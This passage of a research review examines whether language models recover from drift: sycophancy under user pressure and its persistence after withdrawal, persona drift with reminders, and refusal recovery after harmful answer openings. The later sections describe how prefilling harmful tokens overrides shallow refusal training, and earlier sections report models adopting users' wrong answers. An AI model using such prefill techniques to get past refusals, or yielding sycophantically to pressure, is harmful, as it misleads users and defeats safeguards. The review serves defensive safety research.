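| −4.25 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 8 | +4.15 | 21 | 25 |

The first two rows use the same rules and differ only in where the model starts. A model that starts deep in its intended persona takes eleven turns to push out and ten to return, while one that starts near the edge takes five to push out and eight to return. Whether the return is harder therefore depends on the baseline, as it does for a magnet that normally sits in a weak field.

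A small change gives the toy model proper thresholds. Suppose a tenth of the score fades each turn, and the user applies a steady pressure instead of moving the score by 1. With equal pulls of 0.5, the score settles at −5 or +5 when the user is neutral, depending on its history. The resting point on the intended side disappears when the pressure reaches +0.5 per turn, and the one on the drifted side disappears at −0.5. With pulls of 0.2 on the intended side and 0.8 on the drifted side, those thresholds become +0.2 and −0.8. Both versions have two stable states, but the return takes as much pressure as the push in the first and four times as much in the second.

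### Context as evidence

A simpler account doesn't require self-sustaining states. In this view, the model adds up the evidence in its context about which character should be speaking. Text that pushes the model toward the drifted persona counts as evidence for that persona, and correcting text counts as evidence for the original one. Some remaining drift after correction would be unsurprising, because the earlier text is still in the context.

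Bigelow and colleagues give this idea its most exact form. They use the language of Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with prior odds and revises them as evidence arrives. In their formula from earlier, log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α), steering shifts the prior odds and the N examples supply the evidence. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the target character takes over:

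N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Their main test used five personas that a model normally rejects, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B between 0 and 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona, then asked whether a given statement was something it would say. Half the fitting answers were "yes" and half "no", so the model could not match the persona just by agreeing with every statement. They tested each number of examples at a range of steering strengths, fitted the formula on some strengths and used it to predict behaviour at the others. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted takeover points with the observed ones at 0.97. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards chance.

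Steep changes in behaviour therefore don't require bistability, since adding up evidence can also produce them. But this test didn't measure a return, because every example pushed the same way. The derivation counts each example as evidence for whichever character the answer fits, so k pushing examples and n correcting ones would together contribute γ(k − n)/(k + n)^α. This is zero when n equals k, which puts the model back at its prior odds. The derivation therefore suggests that completely undoing a push would take exactly as many examples as the push did.

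A careless comparison could still make the return look harder. With γ = 1, α = 0.5, b = −5 and no steering, the target character's log-odds rise above zero after 25 examples. If the experimenter continues to 100 before correcting, it takes 41 correcting examples to bring the log-odds back below zero. Comparing 41 with 25 would suggest that the return is harder, even though this account gives both kinds of example equal weight.

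A pure tally can't produce an effect of order, but several studies report one. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models equivalent information about writing, planning and coding tasks in different orders. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded in 50.0% of cases when the clarified request came first and 42.8% when an ambiguous version came first. Lin and colleagues warn that such effects can overlap with recency bias, a tendency to give the latest text more weight.

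*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) isolates position more cleanly by placing one piece of evidence at four positions among identical neutral padding. In four of the model set-ups it tests, the evidence moves the stated belief further when it comes first. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), reversing the order of balanced evidence also shifts the answer. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) finds that the order of observations affects a language model's final state, unlike that of a standard statistical learner.

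Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, object on different grounds. If a Bayesian learner generates its own next observations and learns from them, its predictions should stay the same on average. Falck et al. found violations of this requirement in language models. The toy conversation violates it too, because the model's own replies move the score further towards the side it is already on.

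The tally is therefore incomplete, but none of these order effects shows that the model has two stable states. A tally that gives more weight to early text would explain some of them. It would also make returns harder, because the push always comes before the return. An experimenter can check for this by putting the correcting messages before the pushing messages.

### What can make a return look harder than it is

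Overshoot, or pushing past the mark before starting the return, is probably the easiest mistake to make. In the toy with unequal pulls, the return to zero takes three turns after a six-turn push but twelve after a seven-turn push. An experiment should either start the return as soon as behaviour crosses the mark or compare pushes and returns over equal distances. In the toy, the push from −4.25 to above zero takes six turns and the return from +4.25 to below zero takes 22, so overshoot doesn't explain that difference.

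The messages used to push and correct the model may also differ in strength. Ten turns of vivid oracle dialogue are hardly equivalent to ten bland requests to answer normally. Repetition further complicates comparisons by number of turns, because *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* finds that paraphrases of one document can persuade a model almost as well as separate documents. It also finds that models need more evidence to change their answer when the context already contains both sides. A push normally starts from a clean context and a return from a mixed one, so the return could take longer for that reason alone. Using matched messages and moving the model between the same two personas in both directions would reduce the problem.

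Yes/no measures hide much of the movement. If we read the toy's score as log-odds, the model starts with a 1.4% chance of a drifted reply. On the return with equal pulls, the score reaches −0.25 at the seventh turn, when that chance is still 44%. Under a measure that records only the likelier reply, this would count as a full recovery. Visible text can hide even more. In one set of Jones's loops, 182 combinations of settings behaved chaotically, and in 65 of them the most probable words repeated exactly for 2,000 steps while the underlying probabilities kept changing. Shnaidman records the probability of each answer as well as the top choice, which avoids the most serious part of this problem.

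Finally, the return instruction is itself a disturbance. "Stop being the oracle" mentions the oracle, and a stern reminder of the rules may make any model stiffer or more cautious, whether or not it had drifted. Any difference that remains afterwards could then come from the correction rather than the push. Experimenters can measure this effect by giving the same instruction to a model that nobody has pushed and seeing how far its answers move.

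## Conversation experiments that apply pressure and then withdraw it

Of the conversation experiments, *Reset Is Not Recovery* comes closest to a full test of pushing a model away and then bringing it back. Shnaidman had a scripted user insist on a wrong answer and then withdraw it. The experiment tests facts rather than character, but it is useful here because it has a clean baseline for every question and a measure finer than right or wrong, and most studies of persona drift have neither.

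### Three turns out, two turns back

The experiment uses 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA-MC, which invite common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which are harder and cover many academic subjects. For each question, Shnaidman picked a wrong option at random before testing any model, and the user argues for that option. The user first suggests that it might be the answer, then is "pretty sure", then calls it "definitely" correct, repeating the question each time. The user then withdraws the pressure over two turns, first saying that the model should "maybe" ignore the earlier preference, then telling it to reset the conversation and answer from factual knowledge only.

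Shnaidman ran this on seven open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which is small by current standards. They come from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. The main result is the hysteresis gap, which uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters:

gap = p(wrong answer after the return) − p(wrong answer in a clean conversation)

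For example, on MMLU-Pro, Mistral-7B gives the chosen wrong answer an average probability of 0.091 in a clean conversation. Pressure raises this to 0.915, and the withdrawal lowers it only to 0.750. The gap is 0.750 − 0.091 = 0.659, so the withdrawal reversed a fifth of the increase. When asked who objectively makes the best burgers, the smallest Qwen model picked "People disagree" in a clean conversation, but McDonald's after the pressure and the withdrawal.

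Four other pairs of model and question set, all involving TruthfulQA-MC, gave very different results. Qwen2.5-14B went from 0.076 to 0.933 under pressure, a bigger rise than Mistral's, and came back to 0.113. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the gap was about 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero, although Gemma had hardly moved under pressure. Llama-3.1-8B ended with a gap of −0.058, meaning that it favoured the wrong answer less than it would have if nobody had mentioned it. On MMLU-Pro, every model kept a clear gap, from 0.182 for Llama to 0.734 for the smaller Gemma.

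A gap measures how much of the shift remains after withdrawal. Because the script always has three turns of pressure and two of withdrawal, it can't show how many withdrawals a full return would take, but the averages allow a rough estimate. For Mistral on MMLU-Pro, pressure moved the log-odds from −2.3 to +2.4, and withdrawal brought them back to +1.1. That is about 1.6 per turn of pressure and 0.6 per turn of withdrawal, so at that pace undoing three turns of pressure would take seven or eight withdrawals. For Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA-MC, the log-odds moved by 1.7 per turn of pressure and 2.3 per turn of withdrawal. By this estimate, the return was harder than the push in the first case and easier in the second. The estimate is rough because it converts average probabilities into log-odds and assumes that later withdrawals would work as well as the first two.

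These figures also don't fit a simple tally of evidence. In the account derived earlier from Bigelow and colleagues' formula, three pushing messages shift the log-odds by γ·3^(1−α), and two correcting messages of equal weight reduce the shift to γ/5^α. The model should therefore keep (1/3)·(3/5)^α of its shift, which is between a fifth and a third for any α from 0 to 1. Mistral kept 73%, so the withdrawals counted for much less than the pushes, while in Qwen2.5-14B, which kept 9%, they counted for more.

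I suspect the difference depends on how well the model knows the answer. A user who withdraws a claim stops supporting it but doesn't supply another answer, so the model has to rely on its own knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, these models get only 27% to 46% of the questions right even without pressure. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because even among questions Mistral had answered correctly in a clean conversation, it got 80% wrong after the withdrawal on MMLU-Pro, compared with 40% on TruthfulQA-MC. But it had presumably only narrowly favored some of those correct answers. If the same holds for character, a model with a firmly trained assistant persona should return to it easily, unlike one whose persona is vaguely defined.

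### Asking the model to forget, and deleting the text

Shnaidman then tried eight ways of returning pairs to their baselines and compared them. A pair counts as returned only if the gap is at most 0.025 in either direction, accuracy is at most one percentage point below the clean figure, and three other measures of the answer probabilities are close to their clean values.

| Attempted return | Is the user's wrong claim still in the context? | Pairs back to baseline, out of 14 |
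|---|---|---|
| User tells the model to reset | yes | 2 |
| User admits that the claim was wrong | yes | 2 |
| System prompt tells the model to ignore unsupported claims | yes | 2 |
| User asks the model to verify the facts before answering | yes | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the exchange | no | 11 |
| A fresh statement of the task replaces the exchange | no | 12 |
| Exchange removed, reset instruction kept | no | 14 |
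| Exchange removed completely | no | 14 |

The results in the first four rows differ sharply from those in the last four, but the twelve of fourteen pairs that failed did not all keep a large residue. Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA-MC failed with a gap of only 0.011, because its accuracy had slipped from 70.0% to 66.6%. The result in the last row is true by construction, since after complete removal the model reads exactly the words it reads in the clean conversation. The row above it is more informative because the model still reads an instruction to reset and ignore any earlier preference, and it behaves normally, so the instruction itself doesn't disrupt its behavior.

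The summary and the fresh statement of the task also remove the wrong answer from the context, because neither names it. The summary says only that the conversation discussed some options and that no user claim counts as verified. The summary still failed for three pairs and the fresh statement for two. Since no trace of the wrong answer remained, the replacement text itself must have changed the model's answers in those cases.

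Partial deletion shows which of the turns matter. For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the pressure from the strongest turn backwards and kept the final reset:

| Pressure left in the context | Average gap |
|---|---|
| All three turns | 0.462 |
| Weak and medium turns | 0.408 |
| Weak turn only | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

Shnaidman emphasises that the gap closes only when all the pressure is gone. It seems just as important that the weakest turn alone, a polite suggestion that the answer might be something else, accounts for 60% of the gap. The medium and strong turns are worded more insistently but add only 0.130 and 0.054. A user who cuts the most heated part of a conversation but leaves its mild beginning will therefore remove little of the gap.

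Shnaidman tested another method that worked without deleting any of the exchange, which was to add a block of "trusted evidence" to the final message. Across all fourteen pairs, accuracy was 0.368 after an ordinary reset and 0.929 with the evidence, and the share of questions on which the model followed the user's wrong answer fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. Models can evidently answer correctly with the pressure still in their context. But Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmark's own correct answers, and on MMLU-Pro it raised accuracy to 90%, about twice what the best of these models managed in a clean conversation. The evidence therefore pushed the models strongly towards the truth rather than returning them to their baseline. The result suggests that a correction with supporting evidence can outweigh three turns of insistence, which a bare request to forget often can't do.

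### What besides pressure could explain the gap

Conversations of the same length with neutral remarks in place of the pressure left a gap of −0.007, so length is not the cause. Confident repetition is not harmful in general either. When the user insisted on the correct answer, the models gave it a probability of 0.755 after the reset. In a further test on the smallest Qwen model, Shnaidman shuffled the option letters after the pressure. The model chose the old letter about as often as chance, but it chose the old answer, under its new letter, 55% to 60% of the time. The content of the claim therefore persists, rather than a habit of writing "B".

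The control for mere mention gave a less clear result. Shnaidman replaced the pressure with a single remark about the wrong answer, followed by an acknowledgement from the model and the usual reset. The average gap over all fourteen pairs was 0.303 after real pressure, 0.165 after a remark that some people mention the answer, 0.072 after a statement that the answer is incorrect or unsupported, and 0.046 after a quoted claim with a warning not to treat it as evidence. Pressure does more than mention, as Shnaidman concludes. But one neutral mention produces over half the gap, and the pressure names the answer three times, so repeated mention could explain part of the rest. Even calling the answer wrong shifted the model slightly towards it. Describing the desired manner may therefore work better than repeatedly naming the oracle persona when trying to get a model to drop it.

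### The model's own replies

By the time the user backs down, the context also contains the model's answers to each turn of pressure, many of them wrong. Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's insistence from the model's tendency to stay consistent with itself.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, come closer to isolating the effect of earlier replies. They took 150 real conversations from a public collection of chat logs and had GPT-5.2 write new replies to the users' messages. A second model flagged 14% of those replies for wrongly carrying something over from an earlier one. Most often, the flagged reply kept the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user had asked for something else. In one example, a user asks for code that uses a different plotting method, and the new code keeps a setting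 that belonged to the old method.

Huang and colleagues then replaced all of the model's earlier replies with irrelevant text of the same length, kept the user's messages, and generated the flagged replies again. All 96 problems in the three most common categories disappeared. This is partly unsurprising, because a model can't carry over text that has been removed. But the result rules out length as the cause and shows that the user's messages alone weren't enough to sustain these errors. Nobody in these conversations was pressing for a wrong answer, so we still don't know how much of Mistral's gap of 0.659 comes from its own replies. Rerunning Shnaidman's script with the model's answers blanked out would measure this.

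A model can also go wrong without any pressure from the user. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete task instructions into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. GPT-4o scored 90.9 out of 100 when all the fragments came in one message and 59.1 when they came gradually. Models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then build on that answer. Adding a final turn that repeated every fragment raised GPT-4o's score to 76.6.

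GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the message in a fresh conversation and 76.6 when it received the same message at the end of a muddled one. The restatement recovered 55% of the loss, and the rest remained. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. GPT-4o is an old model, but Huang and colleagues repeated the gradual version with mathematics problems on newer models and found a similar drop. Leaving out the models' earlier answers recovered part of the lost accuracy.

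Deleting the whole conversation also discards any useful work in it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, compared two ways of correcting a model's mistake. The usual way is to send a new message pointing it out. The other is to edit the mistake in the model's reply, delete whatever depended on it, and let the model continue from there. An automated critic with access to the right answer supplied the corrections without revealing it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B started with 10% correct. Its accuracy rose to 46% after nine rounds of new messages and to 69% after nine rounds of editing. Editing had passed 46% after three rounds, so by this measure recovery took at least three times as many turns when the old mistakes stayed in the context.

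Choi and colleagues also tried an intermediate version, in which the user sends the edited reply as a new message and leaves the old one in place. This reached 61%, so on these questions most of the advantage came from showing the model exactly what to change, and a smaller part from removing the old text. On mathematics problems, the same model gained nothing from the intermediate version, so the whole advantage came from removing the old text. A vague challenge helps much less. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a study of follow-up questions, when Claude had answered an answerable question wrongly, it kept its answer 57% to 59% of the time, corrected it only 12% to 24% of the time, and otherwise switched to another wrong answer.

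Editing requires someone to know where the mistake is. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, deal with the case where nobody does. Their assistant narrows down what a user wants, one exchange at a time. If the user asks for a flight "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite, it has ruled out the right flight, and everything it proposes from then on will be wrong. When the user rejects a proposal, the method works out how suspicious each earlier interpretation is:

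c_i = Σ b(x)·[1 − ℓ_i(x)]

Here b(x) is the probability, given everything recorded so far, that the user wants option x, and ℓ_i(x) is 1 if interpretation i allows x and 0 if it doesn't. An interpretation scores high if it excludes options that otherwise look likely. The method deletes interpretations with very high scores, has the user confirm those with moderate scores, and keeps the rest.

Unlike most studies, Morosini and colleagues measure the return in turns, counting each question, check and rejected proposal after the first failure as one. Their method needed 46% to 79% fewer turns than the best alternative they tested, depending on the subject of the conversation. One misread message is enough to cause the failure, so any return that takes more than one turn is longer than the push. This asymmetry doesn't require a second stable state, because most of the later turns are spent finding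 the mistake or asking again for information that the assistant has discarded.

### Reminders and persona drift

Work on persona drift in conversation mostly concerns roles that a system prompt assigns. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an influential early demonstration of this drift in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*. They let two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. For instance, one copy might be told to answer in French and the other to be constantly joyful. To test whether the first copy still followed its prompt at a given round, they went back to that round, replaced the other copy's message with a question such as what to do in London as a tourist, and, in this example, scored how French the answer was. Averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, adherence fell significantly within the eight rounds.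 The first copy also began to take on the other's persona.

Li and colleagues attributed the drift to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each earlier piece of text when it writes the next. In a smaller model of the same family, the share of attention going to the system prompt stayed nearly level within a reply and dropped at each new turn. They tried to counteract this by replacing the share π with π^k, where k lies between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This kept the persona more stable than a rival technique did for the same loss of general ability, and it worked about as well as repeating the system prompt. The evidence that fading attention causes the drift is weaker, since Li and colleagues observed only that the two occur together.

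If personas drifted only because attention to the instruction fades, repeating the instruction should easily restore them. Leins and colleagues provide a test of this with much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In their 1,200 conversations, a simulated student with ADHD tells a friend about the school day over 28 messages, half of them the student's. After every four messages, a panel of four models rates how strongly the student shows 18 symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

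Some conversations had reminders after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. In others, a reminder followed any rating from the second to the sixth that differed from the first by more than about 4.3 points. Each reminder took one of the three forms described earlier: full persona, two sentences, or tailored.

| Timing and content | Reminders per conversation (median) | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
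|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Scheduled, full persona | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Scheduled, two sentences | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Triggered by drift, full persona | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Triggered by drift, two sentences | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Triggered by drift, tailored | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. In the scheduled conversations with the full persona text, the rating rose by an average of 0.8 points between consecutive ratings when a reminder was given and fell by 5.2 when none was. The full text therefore held the persona roughly where it was but recovered very little of what the student had lost. At the start of a conversation, the same text had produced ratings of about 26. Like Laban and Hayashi's repeated instructions, the text had less effect later in a conversation than at the start.

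These averages may somewhat understate the reminders' effect, because each rating covers two of the student's replies and the reminder is present for only one. When the decline follows, the conversation that caused the drift is still in the context and the reminder is not, so the decline isn't evidence of a stable drifted state.

Dongre and colleagues found that drift levels off, and their reminders lowered divergence at once. In this experiment, the model was still drifting at the last message. Leins and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the other speaker's requests in Dongre's customer-service tasks keep bringing up the goal, while the student's friend never mentions the persona.

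Since the student is drifting towards the default assistant, the reminders are working against the model's training. In the magnet analogy, this is like holding the magnetisation down in a constant upward field. If anything, the persistent decline suggests that a model in an unusual role may slide back towards its usual manner by itself. Bringing a model back from the oracle to the assistant might then take less effort than these figures imply. However, a user who has spent ten turns coaxing out an oracle usually keeps encouraging the model to stay in that role, and nobody in these experiments did this with the student.

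### Correcting early or late

If drift became harder to undo once it had set in, reminders triggered by drift should work less well than reminders given on a schedule. Leins and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two. Ratings averaged 0.11 points higher with triggered reminders, which is well within the noise, and that method used more reminders. Leins and colleagues point out that triggered reminders necessarily come late, because the persona has to fade noticeably first, while scheduled reminders can come sooner.

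This comparison is a weaker test than it looks of whether preventing drift works better than correcting it. The first scheduled reminder came after the second rating, and by then the persona had already faded in every group. Both timings therefore tested correction, and the scheduled reminders were just more regular. We also can't divide the benefit by the number of reminders to see which timing was more efficient, because conversations that drifted more also triggered more reminders.

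Laban and Hayashi's experiment allows a cleaner comparison between restating the earlier fragments once at the end and having the user repeat them all at every turn, which ought to keep the model from going wrong. GPT-4o scored 65.3 with constant repetition and 76.6 with the late restatement, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 61.8 and 66.5. The late restatement gave the models an extra attempt at the answer, but constant repetition still clearly didn't prevent most of the damage. Shnaidman's script produced a similar result. Its system prompt includes instructions from the outset to be careful and independent and to use only factual knowledge, but under pressure Mistral still gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.915.

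The content of a reminder made far more difference than its timing. The tailored corrections cut the rate of decline by 87%, with fewer reminders than the other triggered versions. Some of that success may be an artefact, because the correcting model was given ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the panel later used to judge the result. Leins and colleagues also never tried tailored corrections on a schedule, so the study can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of their timing. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, gives a single reminder after the session, so it too tests only whether reminders reverse drift, not whether they prevent it. A direct test of prevention against reversal would give two groups of conversations the same tailored reminders the same number of times, beginning with the first message in one group and only after visible drift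 in the other.

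## Whether refusal returns after a model has begun to comply

Refusal is one of the easiest parts of the assistant persona to count, because it is usually clear whether a reply refuses a harmful request. It is also relevant to character, since some jailbreaks rely on changing the model's persona. Researchers have studied how models return to refusing, both in a later reply and partway through the same one.

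### From one reply to the next

*Old Habits Die Hard* introduced the test for residue that counts how often each class of reply follows the other. Simhi and colleagues applied it to refusal, sycophancy (giving way to the user's opinion) and hallucination (here, any wrong answer). They used two sets of questions for each behaviour and three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each model and question set, they simulated 100 conversations of 20 turns, ordering the questions so that each one resembled the last. A program labelled the replies by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". The researchers checked 900 of its labels by hand and found that 6.5% were wrong.

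They treat a conversation as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. The two states are the presence and absence of the behaviour. The trace is the sum of the two chances of staying in the same state. It is 1 when the present state has no effect on the next, and it averaged 1.31 over the six question sets.

The table below shows the three open models' chances of moving between intended and unintended behaviour, calculated from the published averages. The intended behaviour is to refuse a harmful request, to stick to the facts whatever the user believes, or to answer correctly.

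| Question set | Behaviour | Chance of leaving the intended behaviour | Chance of returning to it | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | refusal | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.57 |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusal | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| User is right but unsure | sycophancy | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| User is wrong but confident | sycophancy | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| TriviaQA | hallucination | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
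| Natural Questions | hallucination | 0.62 | 0.26 | 1.13 |

On the refusal questions, a model that has just complied refuses next about a third of the time, while one that has just refused complies next about a tenth of the time, so returning to refusal looks about three times as easy as leaving it. Models also seem to stop being sycophantic more easily than they start. On Natural Questions, returning is harder than drifting, and a model that has just given a wrong answer seldom gives a right one next.

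These ratios don't measure how hard either move is. A conversation can't return to refusal twice without leaving it in between, so the moves in the two directions nearly balance. Suppose 1,000 replies include 750 refusals and 250 compliant replies, with 80 moves each way. The chance of returning to refusal is 80/250, or 0.32, and the chance of leaving it is 80/750, or 0.11. Those are close to the real figures, and the threefold difference arises entirely because refusals are three times as common. If milder questions drew 250 refusals and 750 compliant replies, the same 80 moves each way would make returning look three times as hard as leaving. On SORRY-Bench, the models refused 73% of the time. Each refusal conversation also opens with a sample refusal for the model to imitate, which probably raised that share.

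The trace is more informative, because subtracting 1 from it gives the difference that the previous reply makes to the chance of refusal. On SORRY-Bench, models refuse 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after complying, a difference of 0.57. In a two-state chain this difference shrinks by the same factor at every turn, to 0.19 after three turns and 0.06 after five, and it shrinks equally fast whether the model began by refusing or complying. Replies two and three turns back had some influence of their own, but much less than the latest one. Unlike a magnet below its coercive field, a chain like this always leaves its present state eventually without any push, so it cannot represent a model that is stuck, although it can show that earlier replies affect later ones.

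Even the trace may come more from the questions than from the model's memory. If one question about weapons draws a refusal, a similar question probably will too, even from a model that can't see its earlier reply. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated, the trace fell to 1.09 on SORRY-Bench and 1.04 on Do-Not-Answer. After complying, the models returned to refusal about 65% of the time, twice as often as before the shuffle. The paper concludes that persistence depends on a coherent topic, but shuffling also removes the resemblance between neighbouring questions, so the result fits either explanation.

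A smaller test helps to separate the effect of the previous reply from that of similar questions. The researchers cut the pool to 200 questions so that questions would repeat, and compared Llama's replies to the same question after a refusal and after compliance. The trace was then about 1.17 on SORRY-Bench and 1.05 on Do-Not-Answer, which means the previous reply changed the chance of refusal by about 17 and 5 percentage points, compared with 57 and 59 in the main results. The comparison is rough because the main results average three models, but it suggests that similar questions account for most of the original effect. History still has some influence. In the ordered conversations, 10% of the repeated SORRY-Bench questions and 16% of those from Do-Not-Answer were refused on one occasion and answered on another, although the models always picked the most probable next word.

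GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on sycophancy and hallucination, similar to those of the open models. The researchers did not test them on refusal, because the companies' interfaces filter harmful requests.

### The angle between refusing and complying

Simhi and colleagues also looked for persistence in each model's activations, which they recorded at the first token of every reply (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word). They averaged the activations over all refusals and over all compliant replies, then measured the angle between the two averages. It was 34 to 67 degrees, depending on the model and question set. The corresponding angle was 15 to 28 degrees for sycophancy and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination.

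When a model switches from complying to refusing, its activations should rotate through this full angle. On Do-Not-Answer, switches to refusal covered 74% of it and switches away from refusal covered 81%. On SORRY-Bench, both covered 94%. Simhi and colleagues take an incomplete rotation as a sign that the model keeps part of its previous state. If so, the return to refusal is slightly less complete than the departure on Do-Not-Answer and equally complete on SORRY-Bench.

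Across the 18 pairs of model and question set, wider angles tended to go with higher traces. The rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs in the same order. The paper concludes that models become "geometrically trapped", though it acknowledges that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. Much of the correlation reflects differences between the three behaviours, since refusal scores high on both measures and hallucination low on both. The results from shuffled conversations are harder to reconcile with a trap. Shuffling hardly changed the angles, but the persistence almost disappeared and the rotations became nearly complete, so a wide angle evidently isn't enough to make a behaviour persist.

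The angle for refusal may be wide simply because refusals tend to begin with the same few words, and the researchers measured activations where those words begin.

### When an answer has already started badly

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines those opening words. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The opening largely determines the rest of the reply. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

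Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the rest alone. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful start) × P(harmful continuation, given that start)

Training can prevent harmful replies by teaching a model never to start one, even if the model would always continue one it had started. Ordinary training doesn't correct that second tendency. People who write example replies don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful start that training could penalise. The model therefore gets almost no practice at returning to refusal after it has begun to comply.

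To provide that practice, the researchers made 256 examples in which a refusal followed a harmful request. In half of them, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came before the refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples and, to preserve its general ability, on ordinary requests. Then they supplied the beginning of a harmful answer and recorded how often the model continued it.

| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Harmful result before recovery training | Harmful result after it |
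|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Before the training, the first five tokens caused most of the increase in compliance, and the next 35 added only 15 percentage points. Given the same request and the same weights, the model refused or complied depending on how its answer began. After the training, most of this dependence on history was gone. Llama's win rate against an older OpenAI model in a comparison of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

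Training can make a model less likely to leave refusal without making it more likely to enter it. In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat a single answer as a Markov chain and prove that, under their assumptions, repeated training can bring the chance of leaving refusal arbitrarily close to zero. In their worked example, the chance of staying in refusal rises from 0.7 to nearly 1, while the chance of moving into refusal from other text stays at 0.2. Qi and colleagues' examples act on this second probability.

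### Starting the answer again

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to abandon an answer that had turned unsafe by writing a reset marker and starting again. The user sees only the text after the marker. They first trained the models on examples of unsafe openings followed by a reset and a safe reply. They then used preference training to favour resetting over finishing an unsafe answer, and a safe answer over an unnecessary reset.

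The models learned very little about resetting in the first stage of training. Llama-3-8B reset on 0.2% of the test requests after that stage and on 49.9% after the second. After both stages, 1.5% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model trained in the same two stages but without resets. When the answer already had a harmful start, 2.6% of results were unsafe with resets and 85.0% without them. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, these shares were 11.6% and 50.4%.

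The discarded text stays in the context while the model writes its new answer. After a verbal reset, Shnaidman's models rarely returned to baseline while the wrong claim was still in the context. The backtracking models nearly always recovered with the bad text still there, so a model trained to backtrack doesn't need the text removed. However, these models sometimes reset safe answers, and on the safety tests users waited about a second longer for the first useful word. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a version that discards less text, in which the model names the type of violation and goes back only a certain distance, keeping whatever came before.

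### How far into an answer a model can still recover

Recovery training becomes less effective as the harmful text gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma model that had received Qi and colleagues' type of training. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with at most 1.3% without the training. The training may generalise poorly to harmful text longer than its examples, which stopped at 100 tokens in Qi and colleagues' original work. Different training can work further into a response. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe wording 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between the 20th and 100th tokens.

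Something similar happens in mathematics. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) takes failed solutions by a small Qwen model and cuts them off at ten evenly spaced points. The model then continues 16 times from each point. In the examples the paper plots, the model often reaches the right answer when it continues from an early cut, but at some point its success rate drops sharply and stays low. That looks like a threshold, though a steady accumulation of misleading text could also produce a steep drop.

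A model that doesn't start refusing again by itself may still do so with very little help. The input to a chat model contains a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and refusals in safety training normally come straight after it. *Any-Depth Alignment* reinserted this marker in the middle of a harmful answer. Most models with good safety training then refused more than 95% of the time, however long the harmful text was. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens without the reinserted marker, but more than 95% of the time after 500 tokens with it.

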